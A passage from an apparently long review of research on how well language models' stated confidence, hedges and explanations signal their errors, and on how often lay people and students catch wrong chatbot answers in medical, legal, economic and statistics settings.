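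The study's other main limit is its choice of models. All four were small, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the two Qwen models so that every model answered directly. Reasoning may well change the results. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Models still tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

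### Asking the model how sure it is

Chatbot users can ask the model to rate its own confidence, but GPT-4o's ratings were nearly useless on a Polish specialist exam in vascular surgery. In *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*, Loson-Kawalec, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) gave the model the exam's 120 questions and asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. It got 73.3% of the questions right, above the 60% pass mark.

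The researchers found no significant relationship between the ratings and correctness, because the ratings hardly varied. In their published list of answers, GPT-4o rated 117 of its 120 answers at 5 and the other three at 4. Two of the three answers rated 4 were wrong, as were 31 of those rated 5. (The list contains 33 wrong answers, one more than the text reports.) The AUROC calculated from this list is about 0.52, barely above chance.

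Newer chatbots differ from one another. *Accuracy, Self-Reported Confidence, and Overconfidence of Large Language Models in Endodontics* (Adıgüzel, 2026) tested three of them in April 2026 on 123 questions about root canal treatment from the Turkish exam for dental specialists. The prompt asked them to choose an option and give their confidence as a percentage, without an explanation.

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers given at least 90% |
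|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 89.4% | 90.9% | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.4% | 80.2% | 29 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 99.5% | 12 | 12 |

ChatGPT and Gemini were almost equally accurate, but Gemini gave at least 90% confidence to every one of its wrong answers. Claude gave at least 90% confidence to roughly a quarter of its answers, and none of those were wrong. Its lower overall confidence does not fully explain this, because about seven of those answers should have been wrong if its confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy.

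A learner who looked up every answer with a confidence below 90% would look up as many as three quarters of Claude's answers and find all 29 errors. With ChatGPT, he would look up no more than about a quarter and find six errors but miss seven. With Gemini, he would look up almost nothing and miss all twelve. Claude gave the most useful warnings, but it also made more than twice as many errors as either of the others, and checking its answers would take the most time. The comparison also depends on the 90% threshold, because an error at 89% doesn't count as overconfident. Adıgüzel did not report ECE or AUROC, which would have used all the confidence percentages.

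MetaMedQA is a set of medical questions that also tests whether a model notices when the right answer is missing from the options or the question is unanswerable. Earlier research using it concluded that language models lack the self-knowledge needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) challenges that broad conclusion with results from two OpenAI models on 1,373 questions.

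| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

If GPT-4.1 nano had stated 56.4% confidence, equal to its accuracy, in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.246 (lower is better). Its actual score was worse, so its stated confidence was less useful than using the same figure for every answer. GPT-5.5 scored 0.112, slightly better than the 0.128 given by the same calculation. It could therefore separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it failed to identify nearly half the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high. The two models differ in size as well as age, so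 the table doesn't show how much of the difference between them came from a year or so of progress.

Fewer studies have measured this in law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that three chatbots gave wrong answers with high confidence at rates of 31.7% (Meta AI), 15.0% (Perplexity) and 6.7% (ChatGPT). In one case, Meta AI answered with a confidence of 10 out of 10 that it was settled whether a 2018 amendment applied to earlier events. The answer did not account for the court's later recall of the relevant ruling, which a lay person would have had no reason to look for.

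### Newer models on other tests

Most confidence measurements for the strongest 2026 models come from tests that are not professional exams. They suggest that stated confidence is improving, but not everywhere. On *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar accuracy, at 74.5% and 76.0%, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.141 to 0.069, so the improvement can't be due mainly to fewer errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Brier score of 0.213, about what it would have got by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, clearly better than the 0.143 it would have got that way. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

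GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). On the version of the test that buried the evidence, it gave at least 90% confidence to 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98.4%, but only 96 of them (81%) were right. Four of the five answers with lower confidence were wrong. Lower confidence was therefore a good reason to doubt an answer, but it was so rare that it accompanied only four of the 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better.

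Models are more overconfident on unfamiliar material. *MSQA* (2026) asked factual questions rooted in different languages and cultures. Most models got only 20% to 50% right even when they reported more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.34 for GPT-5.2 and 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall. Professional exams also contain questions about local rules and practices, and stated confidence that is reliable for general medicine or accounting may be much less reliable for those questions.

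More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. Confidence generally fell after solving, which usually improved calibration, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less calibrated on trivia and much less calibrated on logic problems.

People are not well calibrated on such tasks either. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with chatbots on factual questions and found that nearly every group was overconfident. Most of the chatbots were better calibrated than the people. However, most chatbots' calibration got worse after they answered the questions, while people's improved.

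### Hedges, length and speed

Most learners don't ask for a confidence percentage, so an answer's wording is their only warning that it may be wrong. Sadi and colleagues measured how often five open models hedged without being prompted to, for example with "might" or "I think". They registered their hypotheses before scoring the answers. The 142 questions covered general knowledge and specialist subjects, mostly medicine and common misconceptions, but were not a professional exam.

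The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would therefore catch about 25% of the errors and wrongly reject about 11% of the correct answers, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.5. The AUROC was 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64%), but 40% of unhedged answers were wrong too.

Only 2.1% of the models' wrong answers contained a word expressing certainty, such as "definitely". Most of the others were plain statements. Right answers are usually plain statements too, so a reader can't tell from the wording that these answers are wrong.

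Sadi and colleagues also asked each question in a second form that left out a necessary detail. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response is to ask which chief. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, the error rate rose from 39% on complete questions to 52% on incomplete ones. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated their assumption or mentioned the missing detail before answering in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

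The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have contributed to the lack of hedging. The researchers also set the reasoning models to their lowest reasoning level. The models still differed, with Gemma 4 31B leaving 61% of its wrong answers unhedged and Nemotron 3 Super leaving 83%.

On the German progress test, the length and speed of ChatGPT's answers were no better as cues to whether they were right. Friederichs and colleagues found that, across 395 answers, correctness correlated at only −0.03 with length and −0.08 with response time. ChatGPT was somewhat more likely to be right on questions that students found easy.

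That was an early 2023 version, and the time a current reasoning model takes may be more informative. Another problem with length is that it may reflect how users introduce themselves rather than how well the model can answer. When Sadi and colleagues added a sentence identifying the user as a patient, a doctor or a researcher, answers to medical questions became about 45% longer.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics problem

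An experiment with graduate economics problems shows how an answer can become less reliable while looking the same. Akimitsu wrote two versions of each of 60 microeconomics problems, one with an extra passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without. The study is a single-author preprint, and the problems are not from a professional exam.

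The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% without the passage to 46% with it. But the models were just as likely to provide an explanation, and the final answer followed from the stated reasoning almost as often (85% of cases with the passage and 86% without it). A reader who could check only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would therefore hardly have noticed a difference.

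In separate requests, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, they rated the versions with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier, even though they got those versions wrong more often. This difference is the basis for "more confident" in the paper's title, but it is weak evidence. It was only marginally significant (p = 0.071), and a difficulty rating given in advance is not the same as confidence in a particular answer. The safer conclusion is that the models did not rate the altered problems as harder.

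Even without the passage, the models' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Models got 67% right on the quarter of problems they rated easiest, 68% on the next quarter, 59% on the third and 38% on the quarter they rated hardest. They could identify the problems they were most likely to get wrong but could barely rank the others.

The irrelevant passage also seemed to lower accuracy most on problems that looked easy to the model, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter compared with 6.1 points in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy was already zero, and so could not fall, for 42% of the combinations of model and problem in the hardest quarter, compared with 14% in the easiest. When Akimitsu kept only combinations in which the model had solved the problem at least half the time, the trend was half as steep and no longer statistically significant.

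Asking a model the same question again was a limited check. Models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often when the passage was present, which could serve as a warning. Models without a reasoning mode, of which there were only five, tended to give the same wrong answer each time, which a learner could easily mistake for confirmation.

### Competing explanations for the missing warnings

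One explanation is that models contain useful signals of error that their wording doesn't reflect. Gemma 3 27B offers a rough test because it appears in three studies. On the Spanish exam, its option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80. In the study of hedging, it gave 81% of its wrong answers without hedging. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked it 7,227 trivia questions in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* and found that its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74.

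Kumaran and colleagues then showed the model its own answers and asked whether they were right. It approved 98% of the right answers, but also 68% of the wrong ones. By these figures, about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its approval was much less informative, since about 18% of the answers it approved were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers. If a student asks "Are you sure?", a "no" is therefore a good reason to doubt the answer, while a "yes" adds little reassurance.

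The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes internally just after finishing an answer. It predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signals such as stated confidence. Much of the information about the model's verdict is therefore already present before anyone asks for it. This doesn't establish that the model has an internal signal for all its errors, because the classifier was predicting the model's verdict, and the model approved most of its wrong answers.

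Asking for confidence as a percentage worked fairly well as a way to identify possible errors for GPT-5.5 on MetaMedQA, but not for GPT-4o on the Polish exam. This suggests that the wording of GPT-4o's answers was not the only problem. Nobody measured the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the answer options on the same questions, so it is unclear whether its ratings failed to express a useful signal or it had little signal to express.

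Another explanation is that some errors come with high certainty inside the model too, even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly several times. They then added text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the questions the model now got wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

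The pattern appeared with three measures of certainty, so a flaw in one measure doesn't explain it. The same high-certainty errors also recurred under two different introductions more often than expected by chance. But the 10% to 40% figure covers only errors on questions the model could normally answer, and the models were older, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

The exam studies support only part of this explanation. Many errors on the Spanish exam came with high confidence, but Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer those questions correctly in other circumstances. Akimitsu showed that an irrelevant passage can turn right answers into wrong ones, but did not measure the models' certainty in those answers. If every internal measure shows high certainty in a wrong answer, a more faithful report of the model's confidence would not warn the reader.

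Kalai and colleagues instead blame scoring that rewards guessing. In the hedging study, the models answered two thirds of the incomplete questions and seldom mentioned the missing detail, which fits this explanation. GPT-5.5's failure to recognise many unanswerable questions fits it too. But neither result shows that scoring was the cause, because a model might also guess if the text it learned from rarely contains "I don't know".

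Simhi and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions made more high-certainty errors than the versions without that training. For one Mistral model, about 20% of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 before the training, and about the same share had at least 0.9 after it. Some part of post-training therefore seems to raise certainty in wrong answers, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effects of other changes. Claude's lower confidence on the Turkish exam suggests that the usual scoring doesn't push every developer's models to the top of the confidence scale. Testing the explanation directly would require training copies of the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

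The Spanish exam shows that such a penalty would have to be large. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues applied the exam's penalty only after the models had answered, so they did not test its effect on training. But answering every question would still maximise a model's score under that rule. The required penalty also grows as models improve. If a model's least confident answers were right 60% of the time, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be more than 1.5 times the credit for a right one for leaving those questions blank to raise its score.

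## Experiments in which lay people judge a model's answer

Most wrong answers contain no hedge, so readers usually have to judge them by their content. To test how well lay people do this, researchers collect a model's answers in advance, including many wrong ones, and ask people who don't know the subject whether they believe each one. Three of the experiments below provide enough data to calculate an error detection rate, and in all three, participants missed more than half the errors.

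### Forty answers each

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 adults in the United States for a study published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Two hundred of them read answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, whose sources include the US medical licensing exam. About half of these 200 saw answers from GPT-3.5, and the rest saw answers from Google's PaLM 2. The other 101 adults read GPT-4o mini's short answers to trivia questions.

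Each participant saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants then chose their own answer.

The researchers ran GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. For each model, they picked 350 questions to cover the range of its confidence, 35 from each of ten subjects. (The models rarely had a confidence below 40%, so the lowest-confidence group is small.) The researchers picked 336 trivia questions from 5,000 in the same way.

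The table shows how the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations compared with the models' own confidence.

| Model | Right answers, all questions | Right answers, selected questions | Model AUROC | Human AUROC | Model ECE | Human ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.104 | 0.264 |
| PaLM 2 | 51% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.154 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4o mini (trivia) | 85% | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.141 | 0.165 |

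Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities distinguished them much better, so the explanations left out useful information. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' calibration error came mainly from overconfidence in the model.

Participants who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of the questions on the subject right had an AUROC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

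### Longer explanations and more trust

The remaining 179 participants read altered explanations. The researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and produced each version at three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The wording did not depend on the model's actual confidence, so a participant might read "I am sure" even when the model's confidence in the answer was low.

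Participants had more confidence in answers worded as "somewhat sure" than "not sure", and the most confidence in those worded as "sure". They also trusted short explanations more than statements with no explanation, and long explanations more than short ones.

The extra length didn't help participants find the errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read shallowly and treated length as a sign of quality. A learner who asks a chatbot to explain its answer in more detail may therefore become more convinced by the answer without being better able to tell whether it is right.

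*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment with 308 participants. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but many wrong explanations don't contain one, including the $18,000 depreciation answer in the first section.

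### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Participants paid attention to phrases such as "not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if those phrases reflected the model's confidence. They reused the ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching phrase was "not sure" when model confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

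In the remaining ratings, human AUROC was 0.69 for both GPT-3.5 and the trivia, and 0.65 for PaLM 2. Calibration also improved, with ECE falling to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM 2 and 0.111 for the trivia. Participants were now better calibrated than the model on the trivia, but their discrimination was still worse than the model's in every case.

The researchers chose the cut-offs of 65% and 75% because those values gave good results on these same ratings, so the results overstate the method's benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, AUROC was 0.65 and ECE was 0.20. These are still better than the 0.59 and 0.26 that participants achieved with ordinary explanations, but the improvement is smaller than with the chosen cut-offs.

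The content of the explanations also changed along with the wording. When prompted to explain why it was not sure, GPT-3.5 sometimes made up reasons for doubt. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer is A, that they have the same velocity. In the long "not sure" version, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The short version ended by stating that the correct answer was D. A participant who lost confidence after reading that may have been reacting to the contradiction rather than the hedge.

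A further experiment with 81 people reduces this concern. The researchers had the models rewrite their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain. After the same selection, AUROC was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

The three phrases gave participants part of the information in the model's probabilities, so the method can only be as good as those probabilities. The results don't mean that participants got better at judging arguments about physics or law. The method might work better in a real product than in this simulation, because users would have time to learn that "not sure" was informative, which it usually wasn't in the experiment.

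### Why the participants' own answers did not improve

Participants picked the same option as the model 82% of the time across the multiple-choice experiments. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model on the same questions. With PaLM 2, they got 45% right, compared with 47% for the model.

Participants overruled the model on about 18 of every 100 answers. They were right on 33% of those questions, while the model had been right on 39%, so they gained about six right answers and lost about seven.

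The participants did better than chance at choosing when to overrule the model. It was right about 39% of the time when they rejected its answer and, by calculation, about 52% of the time when they accepted it. Their replacement answers were right more often than random guesses would have been, though slightly less often than the model's answers to the same questions. The model was wrong in 61% of the cases where they overruled it, so picking one of the other three options at random would have been right only about 20% of the time.

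When the wording of answers matched the model's confidence, participants became better at telling which answers were doubtful, but their own answers were no more accurate.

The example from the section on measurement shows why. The model gives 45% to C, 40% to D, 10% to A and 5% to B. Suppose these figures are well calibrated. C is more likely wrong than right, and a good warning would say so. But a reader who knows nothing about the subject and switches to another option at random will be right only about 18% of the time, because the other three options share 55%. Even if he also knew that D was the model's second choice, switching to D would be right only 40% of the time. He should stay with C unless he has information the model lacks or can look up the answer.

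A warning helps lay readers by prompting them to check the answer, for example in a textbook or with a pharmacist. Steyvers and colleagues excluded such checks by telling the trivia group not to look anything up and asking the other participants to rely on their own knowledge and the model's response.

### Hedges on yes-or-no questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, found that people gave better answers after reading a model's hedges. In their experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. With only two possible answers, anyone who correctly rejected the model's answer automatically had the right one.

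Most participants also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had actually given these answers in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". Others saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges appeared at random on both right and wrong answers.

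| What participants saw | Participants | Correct overall | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 104 | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 92 | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 94 | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No answers from the system | 114 | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

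(These are estimates from statistical models, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the overall figure.)

Participants caught a third of the errors in plain answers. First-person hedges raised that to nearly half, and their effect on overall accuracy was statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned to analyze right and wrong answers separately, so those results are exploratory.

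The random hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong, but they seem to have helped by making people check. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When a wrong answer had no hedge, they still got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Hedging some answers may have made them more careful with the rest.

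When the system was right, impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy from about 95% to 83%, while first-person hedges lowered it by only three or four points. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw plain answers.

The people who never saw the system's answers did best. They said they had searched the internet for 93% of questions, while participants who saw plain answers said this for only 19%. Some of this second group may have thought they had checked. Across the three groups with the system, participants said they had read the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One participant explained that they took an answer to be right if the title of a link agreed with it.

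Neither experiment showed people the model's confidence as a percentage. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing people a system's numerical confidence helped them answer questions and classify the sentiment of texts. They chose words instead because people tend to find them more intuitive and even experts often misread such numbers. First-person expressions of certainty may also persuade people, so they advise against having a model say "I'm certain" when it might be wrong.

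### Medical answers that doctors doubted

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health want advice, which is harder to classify as right or wrong. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four doctors judged whether each answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option. Based on these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. A later version appeared in NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

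The researchers recruited about 100 people for each of three experiments and showed each person ten answers from a pool of 90. The pool contained 30 answers from HealthTap's doctors, 30 high-accuracy model answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance.

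In the second experiment, 96 participants judged the answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' own. Their willingness to follow the advice, on a five-point scale, was 4.0, 3.85 and 3.7 respectively, with no significant differences. Participants therefore accepted most of the answers that doctors had doubted, and seemed nearly as willing to follow them as the high-accuracy ones.

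The 13% needs careful interpretation because an answer counted as low accuracy if three of the four doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers were probably incomplete or debatable rather than plainly false. The doctors also seem to have known that a model wrote the answers. Doctors who knew the source rated the model's answers lower than those of HealthTap doctors, while six other doctors who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. The low-accuracy group may therefore contain answers that a blind panel would have accepted.

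In the third experiment, the researchers randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor helped by an AI. The "doctor" label increased trust in the high-accuracy model answers but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. Telling people that an AI wrote the answers, as many chatbots already do in some form, apparently did little to make them suspicious of the low-accuracy ones in particular.

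Here are approximate detection rates for the three experiments, calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | Errors detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, multiple choice | 22% | 14% | 0.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, plain answers | 33% | 12% | 0.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | 48% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Shekar and colleagues, blind ratings | 13% | 5% | 0.5 |

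The rows can't be ranked fairly because the first includes participants who saw altered explanations, and only participants in the middle two rows could look anything up. Still, d′ was lowest on the questions most like those in a professional exam, where participants had the least knowledge of their own.

### Chat windows, encyclopedias and forums

The same text may also seem more believable in a chat window. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tested this in two experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Everyone received the same short texts on general knowledge. Some read them as encyclopedia pages, some watched a video of a chatbot typing them out, and some heard a voice assistant read them aloud. The researchers had inserted several factual errors or contradictions into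 the texts on half of the topics.

Participants generally found the accurate texts more credible than the inaccurate ones. In both experiments, this difference was smaller with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia, perhaps because listeners can't reread a sentence. The evidence is weaker for the typed chat. In the first experiment, chat and encyclopedia readers did not differ significantly in how well they told accurate texts from inaccurate ones, but in the second, larger experiment, chat readers did worse (p = 0.029). The effect of format was small in both experiments.

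In the second experiment, it made no significant difference whether participants saw the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia or unbranded imitations, so brand names don't explain the result. Anderl and colleagues suggest that a conversational format leads people to treat the program like a person, whom they normally expect to be truthful. Participants did have a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when they watched the chatbot (about 3.6 on a seven-point scale) than when they read the encyclopedia (about 2.5).

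Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts, laid out as a news article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Participants could generally tell true from false, but the false texts seemed more credible in the ChatGPT and forum formats than in the article. Forums are conversational but human, so participants may have been responding to the conversational style rather than placing special trust in machines. Or they may have read the news articles more critically.

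The study has only two false texts, one recommending urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication. The researchers wrote all the texts themselves, so the study tests the effect of a chatbot's appearance and not the quality of its prose. A convincing explanation from a real model might influence readers more than the chatbot interface does.

### Fewer errors, newer models and real stakes

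Access to the system made people less accurate in Kim and colleagues' experiment because half of its answers were wrong. If the system were right 95% of the time and people responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, participants with plain answers would get about 86% of the questions right, compared with about 77% for those without the system. By the same calculation, access would start to help once the system was right about three quarters of the time.

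The selection of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the full set of trivia questions but on 63% of the selected ones, so a participant who sensibly expected about 85% would have looked 22 points too confident. Selection can't explain the PaLM 2 result, because it left that model's accuracy almost unchanged and participants still trusted the model far too much. A higher share of errors also doesn't by itself change the AUROC, so the finding that people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones is more reliable than the estimate of how overconfident they are.

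The age of the models is harder to correct for. The newest model whose answers participants read in these experiments was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and repeats with 2026 models are hard to find. Shekar and colleagues argue that their results should carry over because newer models still produce false statements, but this doesn't show that lay people would miss the same share of them. A newer model's mistakes may be subtler than GPT-3's, or its more detailed working may give readers more to check.

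*ConfidenceBench* found that newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones, so matching a model's wording to its confidence would still leave some errors labelled "I am sure".

The participants also had nothing at stake beyond a small fee or course credit, and Shekar and colleagues asked theirs to imagine being the patient. Somebody with a real symptom might check more carefully. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero expect the opposite, reasoning that anxious people have less attention to spare and rely on surface cues, but their experiment did not test this.

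## Experiments with learners who meet wrong answers

Learners know part of the subject, so they should catch more of a model's errors than lay people do. Only a few experiments have shown learners a model's wrong answers, and the results differ widely. In a study of statistics lessons, learners reported about 15% of a chatbot's errors, while engineering students in another study rejected 92% of the wrong solutions they read.

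### Errors in the middle of a lesson

Students who study with a chatbot are usually trying to learn the subject rather than check the chatbot's answers. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in an online learning environment for introductory statistics. Their 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask a chatbot for help at any time. The researchers had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics being studied.

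Participants could check the chatbot's answers with an online textbook and search engines. Each response had a button for reporting problems, and participants were offered a small cash bonus to encourage reporting. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the institute where the lead author, Tiffany Li, teaches. When participants met errors, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a control group whose chatbot made no errors.

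The 15% figure may be too low, because some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button. But scores probably wouldn't have halved if most participants had noticed, since anyone who spotted an error and looked up the right information should have done about as well as the control group. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered participants' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to do the work. Learners who follow a wrong explanation and then fail the practice problem may well blame themselves.

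The control group also had a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether learners would be better off without one. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not fully randomize who saw the errors, but that probably can't explain a gap of at least 30 points. The size of the drop is harder to generalize, because the researchers put the errors in the topics participants were practising. A current chatbot would make fewer errors in introductory statistics, and many of those would concern something that no practice problem tests.

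People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less statistics beforehand had larger drops in their practice scores, so the learners who reported the fewest errors were not necessarily those whose scores fell most. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. These subgroups are fairly small, so the differences between them are less certain than the overall result.

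### Errors in an answer that students have to judge

In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen asked 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school to evaluate an answer that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had produced in August 2023. Only 20% identified the false information in it. The two researchers describe the task, which was part of the students' coursework, in Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?* It was worth 15% of the grade for the assessment, and the instructions told students to judge the econometrics and ignore the style. Students also had ample resources for checking the answer.

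Strong academic performance, skill at interpretation, good writing and scepticism towards AI all predicted success. The ability to apply knowledge by rote was less useful. This is plausible because a student can learn the steps for running a regression and still be unable to tell whether a written interpretation of the result is correct.

A second paper about the same coursework, Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, says in one place that 20% of the students failed to find the error. Elsewhere it gives 20% as the share who found it, as both of the other accounts do. The 20% detection rate doesn't show how many students would have objected to a correct answer.

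In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students at one university, all of whom had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student read four multiple-choice problems, along with GPT-5.1's answer and a brief rationale for each. The students then judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

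| Problem | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The error detection rate was 92% and the false alarm rate was 21%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2, compared with at most 1.2 for lay people in the previous section. (The paper's results section states that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.) There were only two right solutions, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of problems. It was 11% for mechanics and 32% for electricity and magnetism.

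The students' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had judged correctly. Most ratings were high, whether the judgement was right or wrong. Students accepted a wrong solution six times, several of them with high confidence, and rejected a correct one 16 times, with confidence ranging from low to high.

Students who used AI tools more often judged fewer solutions correctly (rank correlation −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy at detecting errors, but the count includes judgements of correct solutions, and in 16 of their 22 mistakes the students rejected a correct solution. Frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting, so the correlation doesn't contradict the statistics study, in which people with more chatbot experience reported more errors. Students who felt sure they could spot errors also tended to judge fewer solutions correctly, though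 this could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

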